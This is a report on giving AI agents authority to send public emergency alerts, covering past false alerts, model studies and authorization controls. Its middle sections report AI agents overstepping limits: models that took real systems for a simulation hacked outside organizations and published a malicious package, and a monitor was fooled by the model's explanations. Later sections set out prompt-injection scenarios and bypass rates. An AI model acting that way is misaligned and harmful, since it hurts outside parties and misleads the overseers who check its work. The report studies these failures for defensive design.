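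Other alerts have lost important data on the way to the public. In May 2018 a tsunami warning center sent a test message with the proper test coding, but the message was retransmitted in a shortened form without the coding and activated EAS. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that a National Weather Service spokesperson could not explain why. If an agent had sent that message and correctly marked it as a test, the public would still have received a tsunami warning.

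Taking this software away could also do harm by slowing alerts. Genasys says that issuing an alert after an evacuation request took 40 to 60 minutes on average in earlier wildfires, and that its system cut this to six minutes in Los Angeles County. The company has an interest in that figure, but even a much smaller improvement would matter to people near a fast-moving fire. From January 10 to 30, while the company made repairs, the county kept warning people by asking the state's emergency office to send its phone alerts with different software. This added a step to each alert.

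### A malfunction with no published cause

On June 26, 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) sent a false missile warning to phones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, telling people to take shelter. An all-clear followed within minutes, and then a request to disregard the warning, according to Mishra's *UAE Says Technical Glitch Triggered False Missile Warning, Apologises For Emergency Alert* (2026). The National's *Friday afternoon safety alerts due to 'technical malfunction', authorities say* (2026) identified the Ministry of Interior as the sender of all three messages. The Associated Press' *Missile alert goes off in Dubai but authorities quickly tell the public* (2026) inferred from the retraction that the alert was probably a mistake.

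The country's emergency authority later blamed a technical fault in the early warning system, according to Lacsina's *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*. The authority apologized and said specialist teams had quickly fixed the problem. These accounts do not explain what broke, or whether the system normally requires a person to approve a missile warning.

The system might have released a stored template, treated a test as a live alert, or acted on a false signal from another system. An approval step could have stopped the alert only if the fault occurred before that step. The authority's statement doesn't rule out human error, because "technical fault" is a broad description and the early explanations of the Hawaii and ShakeAlert alerts both needed revision.

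If the system did produce the alert by itself, an AI agent using the origination software would have received no request or draft. The first sign would have been a live missile warning under the government's name. No permission or approval rule for the agent could have prevented it. A record of the agent's tool calls, kept outside the model, would at least let officials quickly find out whether the agent had sent the message. Without one, they could waste time disabling an agent that had done nothing while the real fault continued.

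A downstream assistant that passes official alerts to its users, as Christian proposed, would have delivered this one correctly, because it was official. Its best protection would have been to deliver the retraction just as quickly. Rapid correction is also the only control that clearly worked in the UAE, where people learned within minutes that they could ignore the warning.

### Intruders in the broadcast equipment

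In 2013, television viewers in several US states received an emergency alert announcing that "the bodies of the dead are rising from their graves". Intruders had broken into stations' alerting equipment, which still had default passwords and other weak security, according to FCC chairman Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*. The message's absurdity probably limited the harm, but the intruders could have used the same access to announce a chemical leak or a missile.

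The stations' equipment required a password, but a default password is the same on many devices and is often easy to look up, so it did little to establish who was logging in. The intruders also entered at the end of the alert chain, so they did not have to persuade an alert originator, obtain an approval or get a message through IPAWS. Even careful review by a county could not have stopped a false alert that started inside a television station.

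An agent working for that county would have detected nothing either. The more important comparison is between the station's equipment and the agent. An agent that can send alerts needs access to credentials, such as a password or a digital certificate. Someone who steals them may be able to send alerts without using the agent at all. In that case, the model's training and instructions make no difference, and neither does an approval step built into the agent's program. The system that receives the alert has to enforce the approval by refusing any message without it.

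Keeping the credentials where the model cannot read them also helps, because then nobody can trick it into revealing them. Even then, an intruder could try to use the agent's access indirectly, for example by emailing it a fake evacuation request that appears to come from a sheriff. Authentication would succeed because the alert would come from the genuine agent with valid credentials, so only a check on whether the request was genuine could stop the alert.

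These attacks are still happening. Carr described recent ones in which intruders used emergency alert tones and broadcast equipment to transmit unauthorized material. The FCC adopted new security rules in June 2026, which a later section covers.

### Matching controls to failures

The table pairs each failure with the controls most likely to have prevented it or limited the harm. The UAE entry is the least certain because it is based on an official explanation that does not give the cause.

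| Failure point | Case | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Data about the hazard | ShakeAlert, 2025 | Check nearby sensors that recorded nothing; count sensors with a shared fault as one source |
| Reading of the data | Washington sirens, 2026 | Refuse siren commands for areas outside the federal warning |
| Transfer of the target area | Los Angeles County, 2025 | Compare the outgoing file with the approved area and refuse to send if they differ; name the place in the text |
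| The alerting system itself | UAE, 2026 | Keep an independent record of commands; have a correction ready |
| Access to equipment | "Zombie" broadcast, 2013 | Replace default passwords; make the receiving system enforce approval |

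## How AI agents have performed at writing alerts and acting on live systems

Researchers have measured how well language models write and translate warnings, and some of these systems already supply radio stations and government websites. None of the studies described here tested an agent that sends public alerts by itself. Evidence about how an agent might use that power comes from other fields, mainly cybersecurity exercises in which agents broke into real companies' systems.

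### Writing the message

A good warning includes who is sending it, what the hazard is, where and when it will strike, and what to do. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023) provides standard statements about each hazard's effects and the matching protective actions, so that an alert originator can quickly put together a phone alert.

Human-written alerts often depart from this advice. *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) found that acronyms were common in American wildfire alerts for phones, and that evacuation wording varied even within a state. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an invented example in which people near an ammonia leak must "initiate SIP protocols", meaning shelter in place.

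In an experiment by Sutton, Olson and colleagues (*The Complete Message is the Best Message*, 2025), people who read a message built from the lexicon understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to act than people who read a typical current alert. But this supports using vetted wording, as FEMA's Message Design Dashboard does, whether or not a language model is involved.

For *CrisiText* (2025), Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write about 100,000 warnings for nearly 18,000 emergencies. The emergencies came from FEMA's archive of past alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. The researchers told the model to state the location and threat clearly, include advice from FEMA's public guidance, and use at most 300 characters. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the messages. They found wrong advice in five and made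 small edits to 38 others, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

One message in 200 with wrong advice is a low rate for a cheap, older model, and current models probably do better. A county that sends a few alerts a year might not see such an error for decades, though a national service could see one within weeks. But the test was easier than real work because the model started from a written account of what was happening and did not have to choose an event code, draw a target area or set an expiry time. In the Kenneth Fire alert, the loss of the target area did more damage than bad wording could have.

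The consultancy Guidehouse tested a publicly available model on alerts for St. Mary's County, Maryland. According to its report, *Harnessing AI in aiding with emergency alerts and warnings*, every message included the source, hazard, location, guidance and timing. Guidehouse does not say how many messages it tested, and did not compare them with messages that emergency managers wrote. When the testers requested a volcano alert, the model flagged the scenario as possibly invalid. That is useful, but a volcano in Maryland is an easy case. Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 described a plausible threat, which a model might not have flagged.

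AI-written messages may also be more persuasive. In February 2025, a University of Texas team ran AI-written and human-written Facebook advertisements about emergency preparedness. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reported that the AI versions caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human versions made people feel safer. If the same is true of alerts, AI drafting would make real warnings more effective and false ones more harmful.

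### Recognizing when there is no danger

An agent that monitors hazards also has to recognize when nothing is wrong. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested this with an assistant that tells people how to prepare for their local weather. The study replayed 117 recorded cases from October 2026 through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The National Weather Service had an alert in force in 69 cases and no alert in 32 other American cases.

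In 26 of the 69 alert cases, the model implied there was no danger when given a neutral prompt and no access to the official alerts. Telling it to admit that it could not see alerts did not help. Giving it the alerts reduced the number to zero.

Even with access to the alerts, the model raised false alarms under the neutral prompt, reporting some level of danger in 28 of the 32 cases with no alert. Under the assistant's normal prompt, which told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, it reported danger in none of them. The model's severity rating matched the official one 87 percent of the time with the normal prompt and 53 percent with the neutral one. An agency could therefore change how readily its agent raises an alarm by editing a few sentences in the prompt, perhaps without realizing it.

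These figures have limitations because any rating above "none", including "minor", counted as a false alarm, and the sample contained no alerts of the highest severity. Fadurudeen also built the assistant and was the only person to label the reassurance results.

An early version of the study's data included ten tsunami warnings, all of which were National Weather Service tests. The software had ignored the field that marked them as "Test". Fadurudeen discovered this only by reading one of the model's answers, which correctly treated a test as not applicable. A simple filter on the status field would be more dependable than relying on the model to catch test messages.

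### Translation and automated broadcasting

AI-generated translations already reach the public as part of official warnings. The National Weather Service uses translation models from the company Lilt. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who led a study of the program with agency scientist Monica Bozeman (Yoksoulian, 2026), told the University of Illinois (2026) that bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour translating one product. He said the system takes five to seven minutes for some products, with accuracy scores above 95 percent. More than 30 forecast offices use the system, but GAO (2026) found that the translations were not yet available nationwide and that the agency had no plan setting out the program's goals and resource needs.

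According to the National Weather Service, an office issues a product in English, a model translates it automatically, and the translation becomes available almost immediately. The agency's description doesn't mention a person checking the translation. Grist reported that the translations appear on government websites and weather radio. Automating the translation is reasonable because a forecaster has already decided to issue the warning and chosen the area, and a Spanish tornado warning that arrives an hour after the English one is useless.

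An accuracy score does not show which words are wrong. Guidehouse's Spanish reviewer rated its model's translations about 98 percent accurate and noted one poor choice of verb for "tune in", which readers would still have understood. Another one-word error, such as dropping the "not" from "do not evacuate", would reverse the instruction.

Translation quality is lower for languages with less training data. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four openly available models on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. The models translated into English better than out of it, so they were better suited to understanding messages from people in danger than to giving them instructions. All four did very badly in Ganda and Tigrinya.

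Ticona and Anastasopoulos also asked a model to rate the urgency of various emergencies, which an agent has to do when it fills in an alert. For one scenario, people rated the urgency as high whatever language they read it in, but the model's ratings ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. The models in this study were far weaker than the best commercial ones, but they can run on a local computer, so an emergency office could still use them if it lost its internet connection.

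Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, had a small model write warnings directly in five languages. An expert native speaker of each language chose the best of three drafts for each of 50 events. When the prompt included FEMA's safety guidance, the Bulgarian reviewer rejected all three drafts for 13 of the events because of errors in the text. Without the guidance, the reviewer could choose a draft for every event. Automatic scores, which measured how closely the drafts resembled reference messages, were almost the same for both versions, so an agency that relied on them would have missed the problem.

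Florida has automated more of the work. Its BEACON network takes information from authorized sources, prioritizes it, translates it and broadcasts it by radio in a synthetic voice. It also picks up IPAWS alerts without manual entry, according to Radio World's *Do AI and Emergency Communication Mix?*. By August 2025, one Orlando-area station was broadcasting BEACON around the clock to nine counties, according to WKMG's *‘Serves a nine-county area:’ Emergency channel now broadcasting 24/7 on WUCF* (2025).

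BEACON turns emergency managers' written updates into audio, according to GovTech. Mike Langner, who chairs New Mexico's emergency communications committee, told Radio World that "not much could go wrong" while AI was used mainly for speech and translation, provided its instructions were clear. He expected many hazards if its role grew significantly. Lowell Kiesow, deputy chair of the equivalent committee in Washington State, was less confident even about translation, and said that too many details got mangled. Neither had error rates on which to base his view, and none of these accounts of BEACON includes any. Ranking messages may be the most consequential thing the system does, because an urgent update could end up behind a routine one.

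### Mistaking real systems for an exercise

Agents have taken harmful actions on real systems while describing those systems as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the most detailed account, covering four incidents involving different versions of its Claude models. In each, Anthropic gave a model a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models found the connection and then gained access to systems belonging to organizations unrelated to the exercise.

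Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside machines installed it. Throughout its written reasoning, it described the internet around it as an elaborate simulation. At one point it wrote that a website's defenses resembled the real internet, and that uploading the package there would be a real attack and wrong. In the next step, it concluded that the site was probably simulated and continued.

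In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic first treated the incidents as mostly operational failures, but further tests changed its view. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the session, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized only about 1 percent as real. It could interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so while pursuing a task that depended on the opposite conclusion.

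Hawaii's false alert came from the reverse mistake, because the officer took a drill for an attack. In both cases, an early misreading affected how the officer and the model interpreted later evidence. The pretend siren announcement may have seemed to confirm the attack in Hawaii, and Mythos 5 treated the security companies' scanners that installed its package as actors in the exercise.

An alerting agent could mistake the live system for a practice one and might then send a frightening message, expecting nobody to receive it. It could also mistake a real report for a drill and send nothing. FEMA's monthly practice alerts make the first mistake easier because they carry the same status as real ones.

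#### What made the models stop

Anthropic reran parts of the sessions with small changes to see what would have stopped the models. Adding evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that it might be real, but did not clearly change the model's actions. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was live and on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

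Reminders of which systems the exercise covered worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its turn, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. An instruction at the start of a shift may therefore have little effect by the time an agent is ready to send an alert. Origination software could repeat the instruction in its reply to each tool call, but even an immediate reminder failed 10 percent of the time, which is far too often for a statewide alert.

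Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it because its name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 percent to 23 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the model only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the share to zero.

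An alerting agent could correctly identify a flood and still wrongly assume that it has permission to warn the county downstream. OpenAI reported a related problem in October 2026, saying that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions that nobody had authorized.

Giving a model a way to stop can also help. In one of the incidents, an internal research model lost its intended target partway through and searched for it on the internet. In reruns where Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding the target gone. In another incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command failed, and the model then broke into an outside system. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents are safer when they can choose to quit. An alerting agent should have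 a working way to hand an unclear case to the duty officer.

#### What monitoring caught

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have detected the incidents. One monitor, a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's explanations that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the explanations, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. An agent's confident reasons for an alert could mislead an official in the same way, so the approval process should show the underlying evidence separately from the agent's account.

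Another of Anthropic's tools, which works more like an enforcement point, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's, possibly because that session looked so much like an ordinary exercise. The tool has to judge whether an action is appropriate, whereas a fixed rule that lets an agent connect only to the practice system would not depend on how ordinary the session looked.

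#### How far the incidents apply to alerting

These conditions were unusual. Anthropic had asked the models to attack something, had removed its usual safeguards against hacking, and had not said which systems were off limits. It considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. An alerting agent would have a different task and, ideally, clearer limits.

Later models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was fake, which was true, so their harmful runs are hard to interpret. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks a situation is real is safe only if it can recognize real situations, and the original incidents happened because the models could not or did not do so.

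Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorized actions.

### Stopping before an irreversible step

Outside cybersecurity, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models held back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair were nearly identical, but one had a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, so the agent was supposed to refuse or ask for clarification. A model scored on a pair only if it held back on that task and acted on the other. A model choosing at random would score at most 25 percent.

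The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50 percent. Half the pairs asked only for information, and a model could also lose points by being too cautious, so a lost point does not necessarily mean that an agent took a harmful action. Liu and colleagues found that models' skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at knowing when not to complete them.

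Some agents took an irreversible action before noticing a problem, for instance by cancelling a traveler's flight before checking whether another was available. This kind of failure matters particularly for alerts. An alerting agent might order an evacuation and then discover that the only bridge out was closed. It would report the problem accurately to the duty officer, but people would already be driving toward the bridge. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examines a related failure, in which an agent judges an action unsafe but takes it anyway.

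The software that runs the agent can partly prevent this by requiring certain checks before accepting an alert. For example, it could reject an evacuation order unless the agent had looked up road closures in the past few minutes. The agent might still misread the result.

### Models and tired operators

There is a good case that a current model would do better than a tired person at much of this work. Gonella and colleagues note in *CrisiLangs* that the volume of information in an emergency is a recognized source of stress for operators. A model can draft a complete message in seconds at any hour, and can compare every line of a bulletin with the county's map. A transcript of the Hawaii drill would have given a model the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". In Washington, an agent that could check the staff's reading of the tsunami bulletin but not send alerts might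 have prevented the false alert.

None of these studies compared a model with a tired human operator handling the same emergency. The evidence about people comes mostly from alerts they sent during real emergencies, while the models usually worked from tidy written descriptions with no deadline. Comparing the two therefore probably overstates how well the models perform relative to people.

Long sessions can also impair a model's judgment. At many points in Mythos 5's session, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might was as high as 88 percent soon after the model settled on its plan, but close to zero by the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later. An agency could start a new session for each decision to send an alert, so that the agent would reassess the evidence. But the new session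 would need the information gathered in the old one, including whether a drill was under way, which was not communicated properly at the shift change in Hawaii.

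## Permissions: limiting which alerts an agent can send

In Anthropic's tests, reminding a model which systems it was allowed to access worked only briefly. Separate software should therefore check an alerting agent's requests and enforce its limits, so that the agent cannot exceed them even if the model makes a mistake. FEMA already limits people who issue alerts this way, and a county could add narrower limits for an agent.

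### How FEMA limits human originators

A public body that wants to use IPAWS first signs an agreement with FEMA and receives a digital certificate, which its origination software uses to sign messages. It can then exchange messages with other authorities, but before it can alert the public, FEMA requires a second application listing the types of alert it intends to issue and the area it covers. A designated state official must sign this application unless the applicant is a tribe. Tennessee's form has a checkbox for each event code and asks for the code of each county.

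FEMA then enters the approved permissions in IPAWS, which rejects alerts that exceed them. The software company Everbridge lists the resulting errors, including code 214 for a polygon outside the authorized area and code 215 for an event type the authority may not use. Some software makes similar checks before sending. BlackBerry's *What's new in IPAWS* (2025) describes a version that removes unauthorized county codes from an alert. When an agent is sending the alert, it would be safer for the software to refuse it and give the reason, because the agent might otherwise report that it had warned two counties when the software had dropped one.

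FEMA's Lucero (2014) wrote in *CAP EAS Geography Problem* that the permissions exist to prevent unauthorized alerts, mistakes and misuse. He was responding to a problem in Nevada, which was entitled to warn some areas beyond its border but apparently had no permission in IPAWS to do so. An incomplete list of permissions can therefore block a legitimate alert.

A county can choose how much of its own area to alert. FEMA's *TIP 39* (2021) explains that every alert must name a state or county by its code, but a polygon is optional. The countywide alert about the Kenneth Fire was therefore within Los Angeles County's permissions. A wrong setting can also cause a countywide alert. Everbridge's *WEA Alert Sent to the Entire County* describes an originator who had marked a polygon "Exclude", which made the software leave the polygon out of the alert.

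Fort Bend County and FEMA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) sets the conditions for the Texas county's access. The county is accountable for every digital signature used on its behalf. Only people who have completed FEMA's training may issue alerts, and they may not share accounts. The agreement lasts at most three years, and FEMA can revoke access immediately if the county mishandles sensitive information such as its certificate.

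The agreement also forbids users from programming their devices with "automatic sign-on sequences, passwords or access credentials". Read literally, this rules out an agent that logs in by itself. Lending the agent an official's account would break the rule against sharing. FEMA last revised this version of the agreement in 2022, probably without agents in mind. A county would need to ask FEMA how the rules apply before connecting an agent.

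### What a digital signature proves

IPAWS requires a digital signature on every alert it distributes. Signing relies on a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The county keeps the private key secret, and the certificate contains the public key and identifies its owner. The process has four steps:

1. The county's software computes a short fingerprint of the alert, called a hash. Changing even one character of the alert would produce a different fingerprint.
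2. The software encrypts the fingerprint with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the alert.
3. IPAWS decrypts the signature with the county's public key and recovers the fingerprint.
4. IPAWS computes its own fingerprint of the alert it received and compares the two. If they match, the alert came from someone with the county's private key, and nobody has changed it since.

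IPAWS then signs the alert with its own key, so a radio station can check alerts from every county using only IPAWS's certificate.

A signature proves which agency sent an alert but doesn't prove that the alert is true. Hawaii's false missile alert came from the real agency through its real software, so checking the signature could not have stopped it. The certificate also belongs to the whole county, so if an agent and an official send alerts through the same software, their signatures are equally valid, and only the software's own records can show which of them sent an alert.

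### New security rules for broadcasters

In June 2026 the FCC ordered radio and television stations, cable systems and other EAS participants to secure their equipment, after intruders had repeatedly used it to broadcast unauthorized audio. They have 60 days from the rules' publication in the Federal Register to do three things:

- **Passwords:** replace default passwords before using equipment on air, and choose new ones of at least 15 characters with no dictionary words. Participants may use another login method if it is secure enough.
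- **Updates:** install manufacturers' security updates promptly.
- **Firewalls:** use a firewall or similar barrier so that only authorized people and devices can manage the equipment remotely.

Many stations had not taken these basic precautions. In a 2023 nationwide test, about 23 percent of EAS units had outdated software or were too old to receive regular updates. The radio advocacy group REC Networks had also found 730 servers that exposed the login page of one brand of alerting device to the internet.

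The rules cover the stations that broadcast alerts rather than the authorities that write them, so they would not restrict an agent that works for a county. They also exclude WEA, where the FCC knew of no successful attack of this kind.

The FCC also proposed that EAS participants reject any CAP alert without a valid signature. At present they must reject an alert with an invalid signature but may broadcast one with no signature, so a forged alert is more likely to succeed if it is unsigned than if its signature is fake. The main risk of the proposal is that stations would reject or delay genuine alerts. That risk looks small for alerts from IPAWS, since only 23 of the 20,682 participants in the 2023 test reported signature problems. The FCC asked for comment on whether state and local systems outside IPAWS can sign their alerts.

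The proposal would not secure the older broadcast route, in which stations pick up alerts from one another as audio tones. By one estimate, a signature would add 8.6 seconds to each transmission, and the delays could add up as an alert passes from station to station. The FCC asked whether signing these alerts would be worthwhile but did not propose a rule.

### Authorizing each request

A signature authenticates the sender, but a county also needs to decide which alerts its agent may send. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) points out that an agent with general authority may still not be authorized to make a particular request. Authorization also depends on the action, what it affects, the circumstances and the policy in force.

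Computer security has long-standing principles for deciding what a program may do, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies them to agents. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent that sends flood alerts doesn't need the missile or missing-person codes, even if the county has permission to use them. Another is complete mediation, which means checking every action when it happens. Checking only when the agent logs in would miss later changes in the situation.

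Surapani and colleagues also discuss the confused deputy, a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an agent is a confused deputy if it sends an evacuation alert because of a stranger's email.

An enforcement point can apply these principles by checking each tool call against a written policy. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a design in which a separate service receives the details of the call and marks each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. A "not applicable" result could be dangerous for alerts. If an alert has no polygon, a carelessly written rule about the polygon's size might be marked "not applicable" and let the alert go to the whole county. The policy should therefore refuse any alert without a polygon.

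The enforcement point should also hold the county's IPAWS certificate and private key, so that the agent cannot sign alerts itself. The enforcement point should sign an alert only after checking the finished CAP file, in case the target area was lost in transit, as happened in Los Angeles County.

This arrangement works only if the agent has no other way to send an alert. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that where a check takes place determines which actions it can detect and block. An agent that can use a web browser might log in to the origination software and press the send button, bypassing a check on its tool calls. The county would have to block that route or apply the same check to alerts sent with the button.

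### Text that borrows the agent's authority

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in something the agent will read. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent follows instructions from untrusted text using the authority of the person it works for.

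Suppose a county's flood agent reads river gauges and reports from a public web form. Someone submits a report saying that the levee has failed and that the agent must evacuate the whole county immediately. The writer has no authority to send an alert, but the agent might send one anyway. An attacker could also put the instruction in the comments field of a sensor feed, where an agent might trust it more because the rest of the feed comes from an instrument.

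*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested defenses against prompt injection on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks for each combination of defense and model. With no defense in the prompt, the models proposed the attacker's action in 64 and 84 percent of attacks, respectively. An enforcement point that tied permissions to the user's task let that action through in 1.3 and 7.7 percent.

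A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model followed the attacker's instructions only from 67 to 65 percent, but it reduced the larger model's rate from 86 to 55 percent. Marking untrusted text and adding a second model to detect attacks lowered the rates to 12 percent for the smaller model and 0 percent for the larger one, so for the larger model this combination worked better than the enforcement point. But the attacks were fixed in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues cite other research in which attackers who adapted to the defense got past 12 recent defenses, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A county could reasonably use these defenses alongside the enforcement point, but it should rely on the enforcement point for its most important limits.

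A model can recognize an attack and still obey it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 cases where a model carried out an action, the model had said in the same response that the claim behind the action was forged. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not act once they had detected the forgery.

How well the enforcement point checks requests also matters. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of harmful requests, some disguised with tricks such as an extra recipient or an oddly formatted number. A list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of them, simple checks on the contents 18, more careful checks 6, and permissions tied to the task 1. An agent could use similar tricks in an alert, such as drawing several polygons to stay under a limit on the size of each one, so the software has to add up their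 areas.

The county could also stop text from counting as evidence for a flood agent's alerts. The enforcement point would fetch the water level as a number directly from the gauge. An email or web form could at most cause the agent to notify the duty officer, so a true report of a leaking levee would still reach someone able to investigate it.

Another approach, called taint tracking, marks a session once the agent has read untrusted material and then requires human approval for more of its actions. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, this reduced the remaining harm by 62 percent. They assumed 40 percent of ordinary tasks involved untrusted material. An agent that reads emergency calls would encounter it almost every time, so taint tracking would amount to requiring approval for every alert.

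### Approving one exact alert

An official who approves "an evacuation alert for the river" has left the agent to choose the area and the wording. The agent could also change the alert after the official has looked at it. An execution grant prevents this by giving permission for one finished action. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out a general version, which would work for an alert roughly as follows:

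1. The agent prepares the complete alert, including its text, area, event type and expiry time. The software converts it to a standard format, so that the same alert always produces the same fingerprint.
2. The enforcement point checks the alert against the policy and confirms that it has the required evidence, such as a recent gauge reading.
3. An official reviews the alert and approves it.
4. The software issues a grant that contains the alert's fingerprint and a deadline.
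5. When the agent asks to send the alert, the enforcement point computes the fingerprint again. It refuses if the alert has changed, or if the grant has expired, been used or been revoked.
6. The enforcement point marks the grant as used and sends the alert.

In Wu and colleagues' design, missing, outdated or contradictory evidence counts as a failure. This is a sensible default, but it could block a genuine warning if the policy required two gauges to agree and a flood swept one away. The duty officer would therefore need a way to send the alert without the agent.

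A single-use grant prevents an agent from sending the same alert repeatedly, but it complicates retrying after a failure. If the connection drops before IPAWS replies, the agent cannot tell whether the alert went out. In *Agenra* (2026), a permit counts as used even if the action fails, so the agent would need a new approval to try again. That avoids a duplicate alert but could delay the alert if the first attempt never went out. A good compromise would be to look up the alert in IPAWS before asking the official to approve it again.

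A single-use grant also fails if the software will issue another for the same approval. An agent that loses track of its first attempt, or a second agent working on the same task, might request a new grant. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore proposes keeping a lasting record of the approval, so that a new grant does not provide a new permission.

Conditions can change between approval and sending. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and records that number in every approval. If the authority changes, the number goes up and the software rejects actions approved under the old one. In the flood, if the county withdrew the agent's permission because a gauge had started giving impossible readings, an evacuation alert still queued would need a new approval.

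At least one large company is adopting similar methods. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites a design decision, accepted in September 2026, to use an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" in Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents. "Fail-closed" means the action does not happen if the approval system breaks. A county that uses such a protocol for its agent should make sure its officials can still send alerts when the approval system is down.

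### A policy for a county flood agent

The imaginary county with the failing levee could write a policy like the one below. The numbers are only illustrations. A real county could base them on its flood maps and past alerts.

| Rule | Limit on the agent |
|---|---|
| Alert types | Evacuation and local area emergency only |
| Area | Must have a polygon; all shapes together cover at most 10 square miles, within the mapped flood zone |
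| Population | At most 15,000 residents per alert, and 25,000 in any 24 hours |
| Wording | An approved template, with links only to the county's website |
| Expiry | No more than two hours after sending |
| Evidence | A gauge reading above 24 feet, less than 10 minutes old, which the enforcement point fetches itself |
| Approval | A grant from the duty officer, good for one use within five minutes |
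| Rate | One new alert per hour |
| Time limit | The agent's permission ends 12 hours after the duty officer turns it on |
| Revocation | The duty officer can withdraw the permission at any time, which also cancels unused grants |

These rules can only narrow what FEMA allows the county to do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) uses the same structure for company data. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and an agent's policy can only reduce it. With this structure, a mistake in the county's policy could give the agent too much power within the county but could not let it alert a neighboring county.

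#### An allowed request

At 2:10 a.m. the agent prepares an evacuation alert that expires at 4:00. It covers two neighborhoods below the levee, with 4,200 residents in three square miles. The enforcement point fetches a four-minute-old gauge reading of 24.6 feet and finds that the alert meets every other limit.

The duty officer approves the alert at 2:12. The enforcement point confirms that the fingerprint matches, marks the grant as used, signs the alert with the county's key and sends it. If the agent had added a road closure after the approval, the fingerprint would have changed and the enforcement point would have blocked the alert.

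#### A refused request

At 2:40 the agent reads an email that appears to come from the operator of an upstream dam. The sender says the dam has failed and asks the county to evacuate everyone along the river. The agent prepares an alert for 48 square miles and 70,000 residents. The enforcement point blocks the alert because it exceeds the area and population limits and comes within an hour of the first alert.

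The policy has prevented a very large false alert if the email is a hoax, but it has blocked the most important warning of the night if the dam has failed. The enforcement point should therefore immediately show the refused alert to the duty officer, who can phone the dam and, if necessary, send the warning from an official's account, where the agent's limits do not apply.

By contrast, *Sapien* (2026), a design for everyday tasks, uses a language model to write a policy for each task and returns refusals to the agent so that it can correct itself without bothering the user. An alerting agent might respond to a refusal by splitting the alert into several smaller ones, which the hourly limit and the daily population total are meant to prevent. Surapani and colleagues identify such limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

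The rate limit could block an alert that corrects an earlier one, so corrections need separate permissions, which a later section covers.

### What the rules cannot judge

An alert can satisfy every rule in the policy and still be wrong. If a faulty gauge reported 24.6 feet when the river was at 19, the agent and the enforcement point would both accept the bad reading (a shared-cause error). Comparing the reading with a second gauge would help, unless both gauges shared a communications link, as the stations behind the false ShakeAlert warning did.

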